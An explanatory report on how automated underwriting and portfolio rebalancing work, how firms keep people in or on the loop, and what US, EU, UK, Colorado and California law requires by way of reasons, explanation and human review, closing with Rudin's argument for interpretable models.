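# Explainability and human oversight of automated underwriting and portfolio rebalancing

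## How automated underwriting and portfolio rebalancing work

Automated underwriting uses a model to approve, refuse or price a loan or an insurance policy. Portfolio rebalancing means buying and selling assets to return a portfolio to its target weights or target risk. A model here is a calculation that turns data about a person, a property or a market into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the quantity of shares to buy. American lenders adopted such models for credit decisions decades ago, and a lot of rebalancing follows rules simple enough for a spreadsheet. Newer systems, namely machine learning models and AI agents, have made both activities harder to explain. Machine learning models derive their rules from patterns in past data instead of from a developer's instructions. AI agents, which firms build on language models, choose and carry out their own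 steps toward a goal.

In both underwriting and rebalancing, a calculation changes what happens to someone's money, often before any employee has looked at the case. The customer, the firm or the authorities may later want to know the reason for the decision.

### One loan application

When someone applies for a $200,000 mortgage, the lender collects what she states on the form, such as her income and the price of the house, and buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that gathers repayment records from many lenders. Scoring models most often use five things from that report: whether she has paid on time, how much of her available credit she uses, how long she has held accounts, what mix of loans she has had, and how many accounts she has recently applied for and opened. This list comes from FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*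 (2026), which the American non-profit drafted with a working group of banks.

The model converts these facts into an estimate of how likely she is to default within a certain time. In logistic regression, the traditional method, the estimate comes from a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is one fact about the applicant, and each b is a weight the developer estimated from earlier borrowers' records. The lender or a scoring company then rescales the result. FICO and VantageScore, two widely used American scores, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk. These scores rank people by risk, but the chance of default at a given score rises and falls with the economy.

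Next the lender compares the score with its cut-offs. In FinRegLab's illustration, it automatically approves applicants at 700 or above, rejects those below 600 and reviews the rest further. The cut-offs reflect how much loss the lender will accept, and moving one by 20 points changes who gets a loan even if the model stays the same. An applicant with a score of 660 falls in the middle band, so the system refers her to a human underwriter, who may ask for payslips or an explanation of a missed payment. If the underwriter approves the loan, the score still affects the price. In another of FinRegLab's examples, a borrower with 760 might pay 6% on a mortgage and a borrower with 660 might pay 6.7%, which on $200,000 comes to about $1,400 more interest in the first year. If the lender refuses her, American law requires it to send an adverse action notice explaining why, as it must also do when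 it worsens the terms of credit.

The score is often only part of the decision. Many lenders add policy rules, such as an automatic refusal after a recent bankruptcy, and let staff override the result. Some also run what FinRegLab describes as a second-look model, which applies machine learning to applications that a traditional model has declined. Some applicants have no score at all, because about one American adult in eight lacked enough traditional credit data in 2020 for the most common scoring models to produce one. Even an accurate explanation of the score can therefore fail to explain a refusal, if the cause was a bankruptcy rule or a lack of credit data.

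Insurance underwriting works in much the same way, except that the insurer predicts claims. For motor cover, it might multiply a 5% yearly chance of a claim by an average cost of £4,000 to get £200, then add expenses and a margin. Insurers tend to rely more on price in their decisions than lenders do. Instead of simply accepting or refusing a customer, they can also exclude a risk, raise the amount the customer pays towards each claim, or ask for medical evidence. Many policies come up for renewal every year, so the model prices the same customer repeatedly.

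### One rebalance

An investor and her investment firm agree on a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds for a portfolio of £1,000,000. Markets then pull the holdings away from those weights, which investors call drift. If shares fall by 20% and bonds hold their value, the portfolio looks like this:

| | Shares | Bonds | Total | Weight of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £600,000 | £400,000 | £1,000,000 | 60% |
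| After the fall | £480,000 | £400,000 | £880,000 | 54.5% |
| After rebalancing | £528,000 | £352,000 | £880,000 | 60% |

The trade size is the target weight times the portfolio's current value, minus the current holding: 0.60 × £880,000 − £480,000 = £48,000. The system buys £48,000 of shares and pays for them by selling £48,000 of bonds.

The system trades only when the portfolio drifts outside a tolerance band set by the firm. With a band of five percentage points either side of the 60% target, shares may range from 55% to 65% of the portfolio, so the system trades when they reach 54.5%. Had shares fallen by 15%, they would have made up 56% of the portfolio and the system would not have traded. A wide band saves trading costs but lets the portfolio stray further from the risk that the client accepted. Firms also differ on how far back towards the target they trade. With a portfolio of £880,000,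 a firm that returns to the 60% target buys £48,000 of shares, while one that trades only to the edge of the band buys £4,000, bringing its shares to £484,000, or 55%.

A portfolio with a risk target can sell shares in the same market fall in which the 60/40 portfolio buys them, even though both systems are following their instructions correctly. Suppose a fund holds shares and cash and aims for a yearly volatility (the usual measure of how widely returns swing) of 10%. It sets its share weight by dividing that target by its current estimate of the volatility of shares. At an estimate of 16%, the weight is 62.5%. If a market fall pushes the estimate up to 25%, the weight drops to 40% and the fund sells shares.

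After the calculation, the system generates the orders. At £80 a unit, £48,000 buys 600 units of a share fund. The system rounds to whole units, drops trades too small to justify their cost and applies any restriction the client has set, such as a ban on tobacco shares. Automatic checks called pre-trade controls then block any order that breaks a limit before it reaches the market. An order of this size is simple to execute. A fund trading £480 million would split its order into many small pieces and spread them over hours or days, because one huge order would move the price against it. Prices change before trading is complete, so the final weight is close to 60% but rarely exactly 60%.

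This arithmetic is easy to explain, but the 60% itself is harder to explain when it comes from a machine learning forecast or an AI agent and is revised every week.

### Three sources of opacity

The most familiar source of opacity is a calculation too complex to follow. A points scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its whole calculation. It gives a set number of points for each year without a missed payment, for example, and adds up the total. Machine learning models find patterns that a scorecard handles badly. FinRegLab gives the example of a recent missed payment, which may indicate much less risk on a card the customer rarely uses than on one in constant use. Risk may also rise gradually as debts grow relative to income, then steeply past some threshold. People who make average use of their credit may be safer than both heavy users and people who almost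 never borrow. A loan officer could understand any one of these patterns, but a machine learning model is hard to follow because it may combine hundreds of variations, while a lender that divides its applicants into groups by hand usually stops at fewer than a dozen.

Vendor secrecy is a separate problem that can make even a simple formula opaque to the firm using it. In a 2026 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). For outside systems of high importance, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial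 Services* (2026). More sophisticated mathematics does little to solve this problem, because the firm needs access to the vendor's system and has to negotiate for it.

Automated systems can also change their behaviour as new data arrives. FinRegLab separates online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself while in use, from offline learning, in which it stays fixed until developers release a new version. Banks avoid online learning for credit. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that none of the 13 participating banks let a model go on learning after deployment, and FinRegLab describes American bank practice in similar terms. The more common problem in lending is that a new version replaces the old one, or the mix of applicants shifts while the model stays the same, so an explanation that fitted a refusal in March may not fit one in April. Rebalancing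 systems change their behaviour more often, even with a fixed formula, because each day's prices feed into it. For example, the volatility fund above went from 62.5% shares to 40% with no change to its code.

### What different people need from an explanation

The mortgage applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she could do about it. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that counted most towards an adverse decision, and these help her more than a list of several hundred weights would. An investment client wants to know why the firm sold bonds to buy shares in a falling market and whether that matches the risk he agreed to. For the 60/40 portfolio, the firm can answer both questions in one sentence.

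A validator inside the firm needs far more information about a model than an applicant does. Model validation is an independent check that a model is sound, performs as claimed and is used within its limits. The validator studies the whole model, including how it would treat future applicants, and checks whether the relationships in it make economic sense and will hold if conditions change. If the estimated risk of default fell as missed payments rose, a validator would have grounds to reject the model even if its overall accuracy were good. The reasons given to any single applicant would not have revealed this fault.

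Many of a supervisor's questions are about the people and processes around the model. The FCA will expect a firm to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The regulator's examples of good practice from October 2026 also include human oversight that is more than a formality and controls to ensure that firms can explain decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

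A court reviews one past decision, perhaps years later, with the opposing party disputing every step. It needs evidence of which model version was in use that day, the data as they then stood, the cut-off, the time of each order, and any override by staff. It may also have to determine whether the reason the firm gave was the real one. A firm that kept only the latest version of its model cannot rerun the old decision, however good its explanation software is.

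The banks in the ECB's workshops shared no common understanding of what explainability means. Most said they could give a detailed account of how their systems reach decisions, but some could explain an output only by its main risk drivers. That explanation might satisfy the mortgage applicant, but a validator would still have most of the work to do.

### Where the person stands

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. In lending, for example, an underwriter reads the file of an applicant with a credit score of 660 and signs the approval or refusal. In rebalancing, a portfolio manager receives a proposal to buy £48,000 of shares and releases the order.

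With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can stop it. A lender might approve small personal loans automatically while a risk officer tracks the approval rate on a dashboard and suspends the model if the rate jumps. On a trading desk, the system sends its own orders, and a supervisor can use a kill switch, which cancels the system's open orders and stops new ones.

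Firms use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. In the ECB's sample, banks mostly used AI to support human credit decisions, although they sometimes automated decisions on small retail loans. The banks interpreted the phrase differently, and in some cases the human only explained the decision to customers who asked. An employee in that role neither approves the decision nor can stop it, so she is outside the loop.

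Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission asks for controls proportionate to a system's permissions and potential impact, but does not require human approval of each output or action, according to *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, an article on the news site HK01.

The right form of oversight depends on how much harm an error does and how fast the harm grows. A wrong refusal harms one household, which may lose the house it wanted or pay more elsewhere. It is serious if the same fault recurs in thousands of similar files, but the refusals arrive one by one and the lender can reopen them. A trading fault compounds by itself. If the 60/40 system stops recording its completed purchases, then a minute after buying £48,000 of shares it will compute a weight of 54.5% again and repeat the order. After 20 minutes it will have ordered £960,000 of shares for a portfolio worth £880,000. Across thousands of accounts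 on the same software, such an error can use up a firm's own capital in minutes, and the orders move prices for investors who have never dealt with the firm. A reviewer can take a week over a refused mortgage, but a runaway order has to be stopped within minutes, so trading firms rely heavily on automatic limits.

### How widely firms use these systems

Official surveys show that AI is now common in finance and that firms seldom let it make final decisions. The largest recent British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was run with the FCA and is the source of the vendor figures above. Its results describe the firms that responded rather than the whole sector. Legal 500 reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, but warns that the mix of respondents and the questions had changed. Among the 105 firms that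 completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin.

The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) states that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI by September 2025. That figure covers uses from chatbots to fraud detection. The authority lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no separate percentage for it, and the ECB's material suggests that the share of large banks using AI for credit scoring is much smaller. Ten of the 13 workshop banks did so, and those ten made up about 67% of the significant institutions (the large banks under the ECB's direct supervision) that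 reported such systems in production. That implies about 15 banks, out of a little over a hundred. HK01 reports that 30% of the institutions surveyed by Hong Kong's regulator in July and August 2026 used agentic AI, including for some trading-related work, with varying degrees of human involvement.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). However, a rebalancing system that follows a fixed formula can buy £48,000 of shares unattended without any AI, and a survey of AI would normally leave it out. Limits on AI therefore do not imply that people approve most trades.

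## What the law requires when a machine decides on credit or insurance

An American lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, whether the decision came from a loan officer, a points scorecard or a machine learning model. Most of the rights in European law depend on the decision being automated, and they include review by a person, which American federal law does not require. A Colorado statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027 borrows from both approaches.

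### Reasons for refusal under US federal law

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and in 1976 it amended the act to require lenders to give reasons for adverse decisions. This requirement makes it harder for lenders to decide on prohibited grounds and helps applicants learn what to correct. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains along with an official commentary.

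A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It also has 30 days to notify the person affected after it refuses an incomplete application or takes adverse action on an existing account. An adverse action notice must either state the reasons or tell the recipient that they can ask for them within 60 days. If they ask, the lender has 30 days to reply.

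Adverse action includes refusing credit, closing an account and worsening the terms of an existing one. If an applicant accepts a new loan on worse terms than she requested, the lender has not taken adverse action. A borrower who asks for a mortgage at 6%, receives an offer at 6.7% and takes it therefore gets no statement of reasons under ECOA.

The notice must give specific principal reasons. Telling the applicant that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the commentary, no set number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help her. Under comment 9(b)(2)-4, a lender that relies on a scoring system must take its reasons only from factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose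 it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

Under comment 9(b)(2)-3, a lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. This is a weakness when the model is complex. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its model treats very light borrowing as a risk, and it gives "use of available credit" as the reason. The notice is accurate, but she will probably read it as advice to borrow even less.

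Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which factors to list. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 lets a lender identify the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants. Suppose a refused applicant earns 30 points for payment history and 12 for credit use. Applicants who just passed average 40 and 25, so her larger shortfall is 13 points on credit use. All applicants average 55 and 30, which makes her larger shortfall 25 points on payment history. Both methods comply with Regulation B, as does any other that gives substantially similar results. When a lender scores dozens of factors but lists only four, the choice of comparison group can determine which ones she sees.

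The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with other steps. If the lender refused the loan because of a policy rule, such as automatic denial after bankruptcy, it must name the factor that triggered the rule. If the score fell in a middle band and an underwriter then refused the loan, the stated reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires further disclosures when a lender has relied on a credit report. After adverse action, the lender must give the applicant the credit score it used, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered her score, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. It must also name the credit bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The borrower who accepted 6.7% may receive a risk-based pricing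 notice, which a lender must send to people who get materially worse terms than many of its other customers because of their credit reports. Lenders can instead give all applicants their scores. Because these disclosures explain only the score, the commentary warns that listing its key factors does not necessarily satisfy ECOA.

### The withdrawn circulars and the rule of April 2026

In Circular 2022-03, published in May 2022, the CFPB concluded that ECOA bars a lender from using a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A footnote discussed post-hoc explanations, which use a second method to explain a complex model's output after the model has run. Because these explanations only approximate the model, the CFPB expected lenders to check their accuracy, and it warned that this might not be possible with less interpretable models.

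Under CFPB Circular 2023-03, of September 2023, a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the sample notice's checklist of common reasons if the real reason was something else. For example, if a model refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet this requirement. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague, and the notice should add details such as the type of business or the goods he bought.

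The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice covering 67 guidance documents. It gave general reasons, mainly a policy of issuing guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance burdens. It did not separately find that either circular had misread ECOA.

The duty to give reasons survived the withdrawal of the circulars because they had not created it. ECOA requires specific reasons, Regulation B requires the principal ones, and the commentary requires them to describe accurately the factors the lender considered. None of these contains an exception for complex models. Lenders and applicants lost the circulars' worked examples, and a lender can now argue over how much detail a notice needs without a published federal view against it. Applicants can still sue within five years for their actual losses plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. In practice, a claimant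 would have to show that the stated reasons were not the real ones, and most of the evidence is inside the lender's model.

In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the intention. A lender whose model refuses one group far more often than another no longer faces a disparate impact claim under Regulation B. The lender must still tell each refused applicant why, but these notices are a poor substitute for that claim because no single notice reveals a pattern across thousands of applications.

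### Colorado's statute of 2026

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a broader AI law of 2024 that never took effect. The legislature passed it within nine days of its introduction, by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The earlier law would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems' impact every year and report problems to the state's attorney general. The new statute keeps none of these duties, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It concentrates on notice, explanation, correction and review.

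The law covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that materially influences an important decision about someone. Credit and insurance are both covered fields. The technology does not have to involve AI, so a traditional points scorecard also counts.

The hardest question of scope is when an output "materially influences" a person's decision. Under the statute, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Mondaq (2026) reports that the October draft of the attorney general's rules would presume material influence when the decision-maker has looked at an individual score and the decision agrees with it. If an underwriter looked at the mortgage applicant's score of 660 and refused the loan in line with it, the lender would have to show that the score hardly counted, for instance because the underwriter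 analysed substantial evidence of her own and had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some witnesses at a public hearing on 26 October 2026 objected, arguing that the test should be a firm's actual reliance on the system. Their concern is reasonable because a careful underwriter and a good model will often agree. But without a presumption, a lender could avoid the statute by having an employee sign off on whatever the model recommends.

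Colorado adopted final rules in November. Under these rules, an output may still count as a material influence even if the decision-maker reviews it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

Before a lender uses a covered system, it must tell applicants that the system will play a part in the decision. A prominent notice near the point of application is enough. If the decision goes against an applicant, the lender has 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. The lender must also explain her rights and how to request further details, such as the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used.

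The statute does not expressly require reasons. The attorney general's first draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added them in August. A firm would have had to give specific principal reasons, disclose any score it relied on and the data behind it, identify any factor that triggered an automatic refusal, and, if the problem was missing information, say what was missing. A firm that could not accurately explain how its system had influenced the decision would have been in breach, which is close to the position the CFPB had taken in Circular 2022-03. One of the draft's examples is less strict than federal law. It accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, whereas Regulation B does not let a lender give failure to reach a qualifying score as its only reason.

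Accounts of the October draft conflict. Mondaq reports that the draft dropped the separate requirement to disclose principal reasons but kept the phrase in several examples, which may explain why National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) still lists principal reasons among the required contents. The difference is small for a refused loan, because ECOA requires principal reasons anyway. Under the statute, a lender's federal notice can also serve as its Colorado notice if it includes the additional information Colorado requires.

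State rules on giving reasons would matter more where ECOA requires no notice. In one of the August draft's examples, a bank sends a customer's overdue credit card debt to collections because a system has inferred from his location, credit score and payment history that he is unlikely to pay. Regulation B does not count action on a delinquent account as adverse action, so he would get no federal statement of reasons. The adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

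Lenders that buy their models depend on the developer for much of this information. The statute requires developers to give customers what they need to make the disclosures, but developers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the customer they are doing so. A lender only has to pass on the details of the system and its data that the developer has provided. Lenders and developers must both keep compliance records, which may include the version of the system used, for at least three years.

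After an adverse decision, the applicant can ask how to correct wrong facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She could have a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected, but could not demand a higher score by arguing that the model misjudged her. National Law Review reports that the October draft would also require firms to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they correct the data.

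She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, training for the task, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence without defaulting to that output. These requirements are demanding, but the firm only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

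Under the October draft, as Mondaq summarises it, whether a review is reasonable would depend on factors such as the size of the harm, whether the firm can reverse it, the cost of the review and the firm's size. A review would be presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as food or shelter, but few loan refusals would do this. The firm would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, and a house buyer may lose the house in that time. According to PYMNTS, the adopted rules also set out when a firm can decline a request. Small lenders have no exemption, and National Law Review's *What Colorado’s proposed AI rules demand of the model behind your loan* (2026) describes the commercial reasonableness test as the only concession to size.

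**Enforcement and litigation.** Applicants cannot sue under the statute. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Until 2030, he must first give a firm 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, enough for only 0.4 of a full-time post, to supervise automated decisions across lending, insurance, housing and employment.

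In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. Crenshaw also objected that the attorney general's offer to focus at first on egregious and intentional violations would not be binding. At the hearing, financial firms complained of duplicate and possibly conflicting notices under ECOA and FCRA. Consumer advocates warned against changes that would weaken applicants' rights.

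A lawsuit could delay enforcement further. The AI company xAI has challenged the statute in federal court (*xAI v. Weiser*). Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to seek an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the statute until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication before they become final. Firms must still comply from 1 January 2027 unless the court blocks the statute.

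### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm normally has a month to answer, and can take two more for complex requests.

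The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because a credit bureau could argue that it only computed a score, while the bank could argue that an employee made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, supplied a score about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective remedy, because the bureau would have owed her no explanation and the bank would have lacked the information to give one.

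Under *SCHUFA*, a credit bureau whose score effectively determines the outcome makes an automated decision, even if a person at the bank signs off on it. The judgment leaves unclear how heavily the lender must rely on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. A bank has a stronger argument that no automated decision took place if it weighs the score against income, savings and its own records, and often departs from it.

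In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible to her.

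The Court suggested that a firm might instead explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her monthly debt payments had been €200 lower. An American notice could lawfully list only "debt payments", without stating whether they were too high or by how much. But American applicants automatically receive reasons or an offer of them, while European applicants have to know about Article 15 and make a request.

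The judgment also requires a firm that claims trade secrecy to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the two sides' interests. National law cannot impose a general exclusion of trade secrets from access.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. This avoids much of the argument about whether a decision was "solely" automated. The applicant can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her application, it must tell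 her without delay and, where relevant, tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

National laws implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. They cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many buy-now-pay-later agreements, but not mortgages. A separate directive on mortgages requires lenders to tell refused applicants if the decision relied on automated processing, but does not give them the same right to an explanation and review.

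Annex III, point 5 of the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, except systems for detecting fraud. The high-risk list also covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance are not on the list. Whether a traditional logistic regression counts as an AI system is disputed.

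Most of the duties apply before anyone is refused. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to supply instructions that let the lender interpret the system's output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it should be rejected. Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. A July 2026 amendment postponed these high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

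Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an applicant significantly affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the role the high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. This right depends on the high-risk classification, so it will apply to few decisions before December 2027.

Some lawyers doubt that Article 86 will add anything for credit scoring, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR already requires an explanation of the method behind an automated score, and Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive extends explanation and review to consumer loans where automation played only a part.

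The case for Article 86 is that it covers decisions those laws miss. It applies to decisions based on a system's output even when an employee exercised real judgment, in which case the GDPR right may not apply. It also covers mortgages and life and health insurance, which the Consumer Credit Directive does not. And the applicant can ask the firm that made the decision, which can explain both how the score arose and how it used the score. The sceptics are probably right about ordinary consumer loans, but for a mortgage or life insurance policy that an underwriter has genuinely reviewed, Article 86 may be the applicant's clearest right to an explanation.

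### The United Kingdom, California and insurance

The United Kingdom relaxed the European rule it inherited when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Firms may now make significant decisions, such as refusing credit, without meaningful human involvement on most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which especially affects life insurers. Firms must still tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

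California's rules on automated decisions will apply from 1 January 2027. They cover financial services, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which is a narrower test than Colorado's material influence. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) explains that businesses must give notice before using such a system, explain its logic on request and let people opt out, unless they offer a human appeal process instead. The state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, so many lenders' customer files fall outside these rules.

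Insurance applicants have no equivalent of ECOA, but FCRA requires an insurer to notify them if a credit report led it to refuse them, charge them more or reduce their cover. A price increase is easy to identify on an existing policy. For a new customer, the US Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that the baseline is the price she would have paid if the insurer had not considered her credit score. Suppose that price is $1,000 a year and customers with excellent credit pay $800. The insurer must notify an applicant whose credit report raises her price to $1,100, but not one who is charged $1,000.

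State law often adds a duty to give reasons. Many states have adopted a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, under which a home or motor insurer that acts against a customer because of credit information must name up to four main factors. A general phrase such as "poor credit history" is not enough. In a circular letter of July 2024, New York's regulator told insurers that use AI or outside consumer data to disclose the information behind an adverse underwriting decision, and not to use a vendor's secrecy as an excuse for withholding it. Many states have also adopted a model bulletin, published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in December 2023, that calls for insurers to run a written programme for governing AI but gives applicants no new right to an explanation.

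Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 largely leaves insurance to the insurance regulator. Insurers subject to the state's separate law on algorithms and outside consumer data are treated as complying with the statute in their insurance business. The insurance commissioner may write new rules on what these insurers tell customers. Until he does, an applicant for motor insurance is not guaranteed the explanation and human review that the statute offers to someone refused a loan.

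The table lists what each law gives to applicants and when.

| Law | Who is owed it | What they are owed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | People refused credit, or whose existing account the lender closes or worsens | Principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them | Within 30 days of a completed application or of action on an account |
| FCRA (US) | Borrowers and insurance customers whose credit report counted against them | Notice naming the bureau, any credit score used and its key factors; access to a free report | With adverse action; risk-based pricing notices before the borrower commits to a loan |
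| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | People affected by a decision that an automated system materially influenced, with most insurance decisions excluded | Prior notice; description of the decision and the system's role; correction of facts; human review where commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027; description within 30 days of the decision; state enforcement on hold |
| Privacy rules (California) | People whose financial decision a system makes with little or no human involvement, subject to exemptions | Prior notice; explanation on request; opt-out or human appeal | From 1 January 2027 |
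| State insurance laws (many US states) | Home and motor insurance customers whose credit information counted against them | Up to four main factors | With the notice of adverse action |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | People subject to a solely automated decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Explanation of the procedure and principles applied; human intervention; a chance to contest | On request, normally within a month |
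| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (EU) | Consumer loan applicants whose assessment involved automated processing | Explanation; a chance to comment; review of the decision | On request, under national laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 (EU) | People whom a high-risk system assesses for credit or for life or health insurance | Notice that the firm uses the system; explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision | From 2 December 2027; explanation on request |
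| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; a chance to make representations and contest it; human intervention | Since February 2026 |

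## The case for using only models that people can read

Credit and insurance laws generally let firms choose their models, and a lender with an opaque model can produce the reasons for its decisions through a post-hoc explanation, often from a second model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that the second model must sometimes be wrong about how the first works, so decisions that deeply affect people's lives should come from models that people can understand directly.

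### Rudin's argument

A lender's complex model might refuse an applicant, and an explainer (a simpler model fitted to the complex model's outputs) might attribute the refusal to her use of credit. If the explainer always matched the complex model, the lender could use it to make the decisions instead. Otherwise, the explainer is wrong about some applicants. If it agrees with the complex model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether they are among those affected.

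An explainer can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model fitted to its scores could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not.

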